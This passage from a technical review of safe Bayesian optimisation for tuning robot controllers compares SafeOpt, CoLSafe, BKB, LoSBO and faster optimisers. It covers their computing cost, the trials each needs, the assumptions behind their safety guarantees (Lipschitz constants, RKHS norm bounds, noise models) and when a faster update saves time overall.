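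BKB's sampling prevents this growth if it draws enough points, keeping R within a constant multiple of σ² with high probability. With R = σ², for example, the part of the bound that contains B is twice as large as for an exact GP, however long the run lasts. Earlier noise influences which inducing points BKB draws, but this does not cause the selection problem, because every measurement stays in the sums V and v and redrawing the points never removes an unlucky result. The noise term then has to use the exact GP's determinant, or an upper bound on it, instead of G.

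BKB has no safety constraint. Its guarantee limits the regret, the total reward lost compared with always trying the best candidate, but an algorithm with low regret may still try some very bad candidates. Its confidence intervals are more useful for safe learning. An engineer could use such intervals in the SafeOpt loop after dividing δ among the reward and the constraints, but would still need a valid norm bound B.

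Lederer and colleagues' objection is stronger for a fast control loop. BKB redraws its inducing points after every trial and recomputes V from the stored results, which is a lot of computation for a machine that takes 1,000 measurements a second.

### When sketching is sublinear

Whether the cost of BKB grows more slowly than n depends on the kernel and the dimension. Matérn kernels, a common family, have a parameter ν that sets how smooth the functions are. If the trials spread evenly over the space, the i-th eigenvalue of K is roughly proportional to

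n · i^(−(2ν+d)/d).

Only eigenvalues above the noise level count toward the effective dimension. The i-th eigenvalue falls to that level when i is of order n^(d/(2ν+d)), so the effective dimension grows at this rate. Its square grows as n^(2d/(2ν+d)), which is sublinear in n only if d < 2ν.

| Exponent of n in d_eff² | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν = 1/2 (rough functions) | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.71 |
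| ν = 3/2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| ν = 5/2 (smoother functions) | 0.57 | 0.75 | 1.09 |

For the robot arm with three stiffness settings and ν = 5/2, a hundred times more data would require about 32 times as much work per step. With six settings, the work would grow slightly faster than linearly. It grows much more slowly with the squared exponential kernel, which models functions as extremely smooth, because the effective dimension then grows only as a power of log n. The effective dimension is also lower when a safe learner concentrates its trials in a small area than when it spreads them evenly.

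On a finite set of D candidates, updating the exact GP takes order D² operations. The sketching method BKB takes order D · d_eff², which is smaller only if the effective dimension d_eff is below √D, or about 89 for 8,000 candidates. BKB's advantage in memory is larger, since it stores D · d_eff numbers instead of D².

### Fast optimisers without a safety bound

Optimisation is much easier to speed up when any trial is allowed. In that setting, several methods from 2026 speed up Bayesian optimisation, which uses a probabilistic model to choose the next trial.

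Schneider and Welch (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization in Linear Time*, divide the search space into regions and give each region its own GP with a limited number of data points. The computation per trial then stops growing, so the total computation is linear in the number of trials. Their method, TreeBO, found better solutions than a standard library on all seven test functions, with 6 to 124 dimensions. In these tests the limit was 50 to 75 percent of all the trials, so the largest model was still at least half the size it would have been without a limit. A 50 percent limit makes the last factorisation eight times faster.

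TreeBO groups the data by measured value as well as position, and adds the nearest points from elsewhere to small regions. Schneider and Welch assume exact measurements. If the measurements were noisy, the noise would directly affect which GP a data point belongs to, and the usual error bounds would not hold for the separate GPs.

*Frugal Bayesian Optimization* (Krokidas, Rekatsinas and colleagues, 2026) replaces the GP altogether. It compares the GP over 1,000 trials with random forests (which average many decision trees), a boosted-tree model and a spline model. Training time grew about linearly for the three alternatives and faster for the GP. On the eight benchmark functions, random forests gave the best results for a given computing time, and boosted trees usually gave the best results for a given number of trials. The GP came last or second to last on most of the functions.

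A random forest measures uncertainty by how much its trees disagree. Beyond the edge of the data, each tree extends the value of its outermost region, so the trees may agree closely about untried candidates. An optimiser may waste or miss some trials as a result. A safe learner expands its safe set at this edge, and it cannot certify any candidate there as safe without a bound on how far the forest's prediction is from the true function.

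Doumont, Moss and Hennig (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Optimization Through Linear Models*, report performance similar to the best existing methods at more than 100 to 1,000 times the speed, on problems with about ten to over 6,000 dimensions. For continuous problems, they map each candidate onto a sphere and fit a linear model there. Updating the linear model already took little compute, so most of the speed-up comes from fitting fewer kernel parameters and searching faster for the next trial.

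A linear model has a small, fixed number of weights, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' technique gives a valid error bound for it if the true function is linear in the chosen features. A rough fit is enough for optimisation if it helps find better candidates. But if a safety constraint deviated from the linear form by an unknown amount, the error bound would be false, and the engineer would have to supply a limit on that deviation before the first trial.

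## What cheaper updates cost in samples, safe area and assumptions

A learner with fast updates can still take longer overall if it needs more trials. It may also end with a smaller safe set, or depend on a constant that the engineer cannot check. The most direct evidence on these drawbacks comes from a comparison of CoLSafe and SafeOpt that Baumann and colleagues ran in 2023 and repeated in 2025.

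### CoLSafe and SafeOpt on a simulated arm

Both algorithms tuned the controller of a simulated seven-joint arm that had to reach a set point without hitting an obstacle. The controller's gains came from a linear quadratic regulator, a standard design method that balances tracking error against control effort. Each algorithm tuned two numbers, the exponents of the weights on error and effort. The design method used a simplified model of the arm, so its gains could serve as a seed but could still be improved.

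SafeOpt used a GP with a Matérn kernel (ν = 3/2). CoLSafe used the same kernel as its averaging weight, with a length scale of 0.05, a bandwidth λ of 0.5 and L = 1.75. CoLSafe's safe set was much larger than SafeOpt's after the first trial but stopped growing by trial 60, while SafeOpt's kept growing and ended larger. Baumann and colleagues found that in the last of 410 trials, CoLSafe took 12.3 seconds to update the safe set and suggest the next candidate, while SafeOpt took about an hour. The 2023 run gave almost the same times.

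CoLSafe's early lead probably comes from the constant L rather than the estimator. If SafeOpt had used the same L in its safe-set test, one trial at the seed should have certified at least as large an area as CoLSafe did, because a GP's error bound there does not include the bias limit Lλ. SafeOpt's small first safe set therefore suggests that the program ran the variant without L, which certifies a candidate only if its own lower bound clears the threshold. Baumann and colleagues do not say which variant they used, and they warn that the result depends on the kernels and settings.

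In further runs of CoLSafe with bandwidths of 1, 1.5 and 1.75, the reward improved faster with smaller bandwidths, and the box kernel did better than the Matérn kernel. Both results fit the error bound. A smaller bandwidth λ lowers the bound's limit on bias. For a given λ, the box kernel gives every trial in the window full weight, which lowers the limit on noise.

On the real arm, with its three stiffness settings, CoLSafe raised the reward faster than SafeOpt and caused no failures. The comparison uses rewards from extra trials, one after every five, in which the arm ran the algorithm's current best guess. The experiment shows that CoLSafe works on hardware, but not whether its smaller safe set would have reduced the reward in a longer run.

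### Where the hour went

Baumann and colleagues attribute the difference in computing time to the cubic scaling of GPs, but by the earlier operation count, factorising the matrix takes only a fraction of a second. Neither paper gives the grid size or links to the code, so the table assumes a grid of 100 by 100 candidates, half of them certified, and one constraint.

| Step at trial 410 | Operations | Time at a billion per second |
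|---|---|---|
| Factorising the matrix | 23 million | 0.02 s |
| Variance at all 10,000 candidates | 1.7 billion | 1.7 s |
| Expander search with L | 25 million comparisons | well under 1 s |
| Expander search without L, new GP variance for every pair | 4.2 trillion | 70 min |
| The same search with stored solves | 10 billion | 10 s |

Without L, the learner cannot use distance to find potential expanders. Berkenkamp and colleagues describe a variant that adds a hypothetical measurement at a safe candidate to the GP, then checks whether any uncertified candidate would then pass the safety test. A simple implementation recomputes the variance for each of the 25 million pairs, using n² operations per pair. Storing the triangular solves reduces this to about n operations per pair.

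An expander search of this kind could therefore account for the hour, and better programming could reduce it to about the time CoLSafe took. This calculation uses an assumed grid, and only the original code could confirm it. Estimation also takes up little of CoLSafe's 12.3 seconds, since 10,000 candidates and 410 trials require only 4.1 million weights. The 300-fold difference in time is therefore weak evidence of how the two estimators compare.

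### The kernel cut-off

The CoLSafe proof requires the weight to be zero beyond the distance λ, which was 0.5 in these experiments. Baumann and colleagues write that they set it to zero where ‖a − a′‖ is 1 or more. This meets the requirement if they mean the distance divided by λ. If they mean the distance itself, the nonzero weights extend twice as far as the proof allows, and the bias limit should be 1.75 instead of 0.875.

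The mismatch would have had almost no effect here, because a Matérn kernel with a length scale of 0.05 gives a point at distance 0.5 a weight below one millionth. Even if all 410 trials lay beyond that distance, they would add at most 0.0002/κ to the error, where κ is the total weight at the candidate. For a noise level of 0.01 on the assumed grid, the noise limit is about 0.07/κ when κ is at most 1, which is hundreds of times larger. With a box kernel, the same mistake would make the bias limit false.

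The short length scale has a larger effect on how much CoLSafe can certify. The weight falls to 0.48 at a distance of 0.05 and to 0.008 at 0.2, so the estimate depends almost entirely on trials within 0.2, but the error bound still includes the bias limit for a distance of 0.5. Setting both λ and the cut-off to 0.2 would have reduced the bias limit from 0.875 to 0.35 while losing very little data.

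### How many more trials a smaller error takes

A narrower window reduces the bias limit but requires more trials. In d dimensions, a domain with sides of length 1 contains about (1/λ)^d separate neighbourhoods of radius λ. Each neighbourhood needs a number of trials proportional to 1/λ² to bring the noise limit down to Lλ. The total therefore grows as (1/λ)^(d+2), ignoring a logarithmic factor. Halving the error takes about 16 times as many trials in two dimensions, 32 times in three and 256 times in six.

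For example, in a cube with 64,000 candidates, L = 1, σ = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and a box kernel, an error bound of 0.2 with λ = 0.1 requires 16 trials in each of about 1,000 neighbourhoods. At 30 seconds per trial, this takes between five and six days. An error bound of 0.1 with λ = 0.05 requires 65 trials in each of 8,000 neighbourhoods, which takes half a year. A safe learner may need far fewer trials because it can skip regions that it cannot certify or that have no prospect of a good reward.

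For a GP, the number of trials needed to reduce the error bound depends on the kernel. If the trials are spread evenly, the average standard deviation at the tried candidates is σ√(d_eff/n), where d_eff is the effective dimension used by BKB. The multiplier in the error bound grows roughly as √d_eff, so the bound shrinks as d_eff/√n. With the squared exponential kernel, d_eff grows as a power of log n, so halving the bound takes about four times as many trials, apart from logarithmic factors.

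With a Matérn kernel (ν = 5/2) in three dimensions, d_eff grows as n^(3/8), and halving the bound takes about 256 times as many trials, compared with 32 times for local averaging. The GP therefore guarantees better accuracy per trial only if we assume a very smooth function. These rates apply to long runs on a fine grid. On a fixed grid, both methods eventually have enough data at each candidate that halving the noise part of the bound takes about four times as many trials.

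### Safe candidates that CoLSafe cannot certify

CoLSafe's error bound β always exceeds Lλ, which limits how close to the threshold it can certify candidates. Suppose a certified candidate a vouches for a′, and the estimate at a is no higher than the true value. Then g(a) is at least l(a) + β, and the Lipschitz condition gives

g(a′) ≥ g(a) − L · ‖a − a′‖ ≥ l(a) + β − L · ‖a − a′‖ ≥ c + β.

Every newly certified candidate's true constraint value is therefore at least β above the threshold, unless CoLSafe overestimates that value. With the settings from the arm experiments, β is more than 0.875. This required margin may explain why CoLSafe's safe set stopped growing by trial 60. A GP's error bound has no such minimum, so SafeOpt can keep certifying candidates closer to the threshold.

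The missing candidates may include the best ones. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) tuned the same two exponents on a simulated arm, requiring the distance to the target to shrink sufficiently. They found that rewards were high where constraint values were low. In a task like this, a method that stays well away from the threshold gives up reward.

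### Lipschitz constant or norm bound

CoLSafe requires a Lipschitz constant L, while the usual GP bounds require an upper limit B on the RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues argue that an engineer cannot obtain B in practice. They review the known formulas for the norm and find none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical upper bound. Formulas based on function values at finitely many points generally give lower bounds, and they need exact values, which noisy experiments do not provide. Another formula describes the norm as a kind of energy that is larger for rapidly varying functions, which helps an engineer understand the norm but does not give a number for it.

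Fiedler and colleagues also tested what happens when B is too small. They reused the synthetic function from their test of the constant multiplier 2 and ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times with the full theoretical multiplier and δ = 0.01. No run violated the constraint when B was the true norm, but 1,338 runs did when B was 2.5, a quarter of the norm of 10 they used to generate such functions. That is far above the limit of about 100 implied by δ.

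The norm bound is also a stronger assumption than a Lipschitz bound. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, length scale ℓ and k(a, a) = 1, a norm bound of B implies a Lipschitz constant of √3 · B/ℓ. With B = 5 and ℓ = 0.1, this constant is 87, which is usually far too large to be useful. A Lipschitz bound does not imply a norm bound, because Lipschitz functions can have kinks, which are impossible for functions in this RKHS.

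This matters for collision constraints because the smallest distance to an obstacle along a trajectory usually has a kink where the moment of closest approach switches from one part of the motion to another. A smooth function can approximate the kink, but its norm grows as the approximation improves.

A Lipschitz constant L has to cover the steepest place that matters, and controllers are often most sensitive near the edge of stability. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* gives the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a fixed number at every step. After 100,000 steps, a state that started at 1 has decayed to about 0.00005 if that number is 0.9999, and has grown exponentially to about 22,000 if it is 1.0001. An L that covers this jump would prevent almost all exploration in the stable region. The paper makes this point about norms and proposes separate norm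 bounds for small regions.

If L is too small, the guarantee fails as well. In the one-dimensional example from the start, L = 1 and a lower bound of 0.30 at the setting 0.50 certified every candidate up to 0.80. If the true value at 0.50 is 0.40 above the threshold and falls by 1.5 per unit of distance, the value at 0.80 is 0.05 below the threshold.

Baumann and colleagues plan to estimate L from data. Fiedler and colleagues object that the trials needed to collect this data must already be safe. For a strict guarantee, the engineer therefore needs a value of L before the first trial, for instance from how far the hand can move when a stiffness changes.

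### Safety without an estimator

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm called LoSBO, whose safety depends only on L and a hard limit E on the measurement noise. After a measurement y at candidate a, it certifies a new candidate a′ if

y − E − L · ‖a − a′‖ ≥ c.

The true value at a is at least y − E, so a′ must be safe. Unlike the usual guarantees, this one holds with certainty if L and E are correct. The method still uses a GP to choose which safe candidate to try next, but the GP's error bound no longer affects safety, so the engineer can tune the multiplier freely.

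The safety test takes one distance calculation per candidate, however many data points there are. Any faster estimator, including a random forest or a sparse GP without a valid error bound, could therefore replace the GP without invalidating the safety proof. Fiedler and colleagues did not test such a replacement. LoSBO performed very well with a GP in their experiments, but they have no proof that it explores the whole reachable set and suspect that in some cases it does not.

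LoSBO does not average measurements, so noise reduces every certified margin. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, but a bound that holds with high probability is enough for a probabilistic guarantee. For σ = 0.05, one constraint and 400 trials, the chance that any measurement is more than 0.21 too high is at most 5 percent. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates and λ = 0.1, CoLSafe's error bound was 0.42 after one nearby trial and 0.205 after ten. A rule that uses single measurements can therefore certify more than local averaging until each neighbourhood has about ten trials.

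### Estimating the norm from data

The algorithm in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* estimates B during the run. In each round, it generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements up to noise and computes their norms. It discards up to nearly 80 of the largest norms as outliers and uses the next largest as B. As data accumulate, the random functions become more alike and the estimate tightens.

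In the paper's tests on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too low for only two. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt was too cautious to find the optimum with B = 25 and tried unsafe candidates with B = 1. The new algorithm stayed safe and found the optimum.

The guarantee holds only if the true function's norm is drawn at random from the same distribution as the generated functions' norms. The paper acknowledges that nobody can sample from the distribution that real functions come from, and that this condition amounts to a prior belief about the function. The algorithm therefore relies on a guess about which functions are typical instead of a guess at B. With its settings, the paper claims that the whole run is safe with a probability of about 89 percent, at a confidence level of 99 percent.

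The estimate also takes computation. Each random function in one dimension has at least 500 kernel bumps, so calculating its norm directly takes about 250,000 operations, or 250 million for all 1,000 functions. This is about ten times as many as factorising the GP's matrix takes for 410 data points. Work on such estimates continues, for example in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026).

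### Noise that does not fit the assumption

The usual GP bounds and the CoLSafe bound both assume sub-Gaussian noise with a known level σ, which excludes noise with frequent large outliers. Tokmak and colleagues instead assume that they can sample from the noise distribution. Before each trial, their algorithm draws random noise values and takes the largest as the noise limit for that trial. It then uses the limits for all trials to compute the multiplier of the GP's standard deviation. The algorithm still requires the RKHS norm.

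In a synthetic test with heavy-tailed noise, SafeOpt with the standard bound violated the constraint and the new algorithm did not. However, the standard bound used a noise level of 0.00001, while the actual noise at a setting of 1 had a standard deviation of about 0.22. The wrong noise level, rather than the heavy tails, may have caused the violation.

The proof also has a gap much like the one in the first CoLSafe proof. It shows that the noise in each trial exceeds its limit with probability at most ν, then assumes that the noise stays within its limits in all trials with probability 1 − ν. With ν = 0.1 and 200 trials, the noise may well exceed its limit at least once. The combined bound may still hold, because most noise values are far below their limits, but the proof does not establish this.

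If the number of trials is known in advance, the engineer can divide ν by it. For 200 trials and one function, this increases the number of noise samples in the last round from about 170 to 36,000, which is still very little computation. It also raises the noise limits, which makes the learner more conservative.

### When a faster update saves time

Suppose a trial takes T seconds and a GP method spends C seconds computing per trial on average. A faster method needs r times as many trials and c seconds of computation for each. It finishes first if

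r · (T + c) < T + C.

If the faster method needs three times as many trials and almost no computation, it takes less total time only if the GP method's computing time per trial, C, is more than twice the length of a trial, T. With 30-second trials, the GP method would have to compute for more than a minute per trial for the faster method to save time.

An efficient GP program stays far below that. In the earlier example with 8,000 candidates, computing the variances after 400 trials took about a quarter of a second. On a small processor a hundred times slower, this would take 26 seconds, and the GP method would still finish first, though it may need more memory than such a device has.

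The answer is different for the SafeOpt program in the arm experiment. If its computing time per trial grew with n² and reached an hour at trial 410, the average per trial would exceed a minute after about 92 trials. From then on, a method that needed three times as many trials would be faster. Replacing the estimator would save time in that case, but so would a better expander search.

The balance also changes when trials are very short. In the earlier control loop with 100 measurements a second, T is 10 milliseconds. Beyond 10,000 data points, an exact GP update takes longer than T and misses its deadline, before it exceeds 2T at about 14,000.

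Baumann and colleagues recommend CoLSafe for embedded devices and higher-dimensional systems, and SafeOpt when computing power is plentiful and the largest possible safe set matters. Their advice is reasonable for embedded devices if data arrive quickly or memory is limited. It is harder to support for higher dimensions, because local averaging needs many more trials there and both methods search the same grid. With 64 million candidates in six dimensions, half of them certified, comparing all pairs takes about 10¹⁵ steps, or more than a day per trial at ten billion steps a second.

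The break-even formula also holds only if the faster method can reach the same result. With a fixed λ, CoLSafe may never certify some candidates that SafeOpt can reach, however many trials it runs. To certify them, the engineer would have to choose a smaller λ before the run, which requires more trials.
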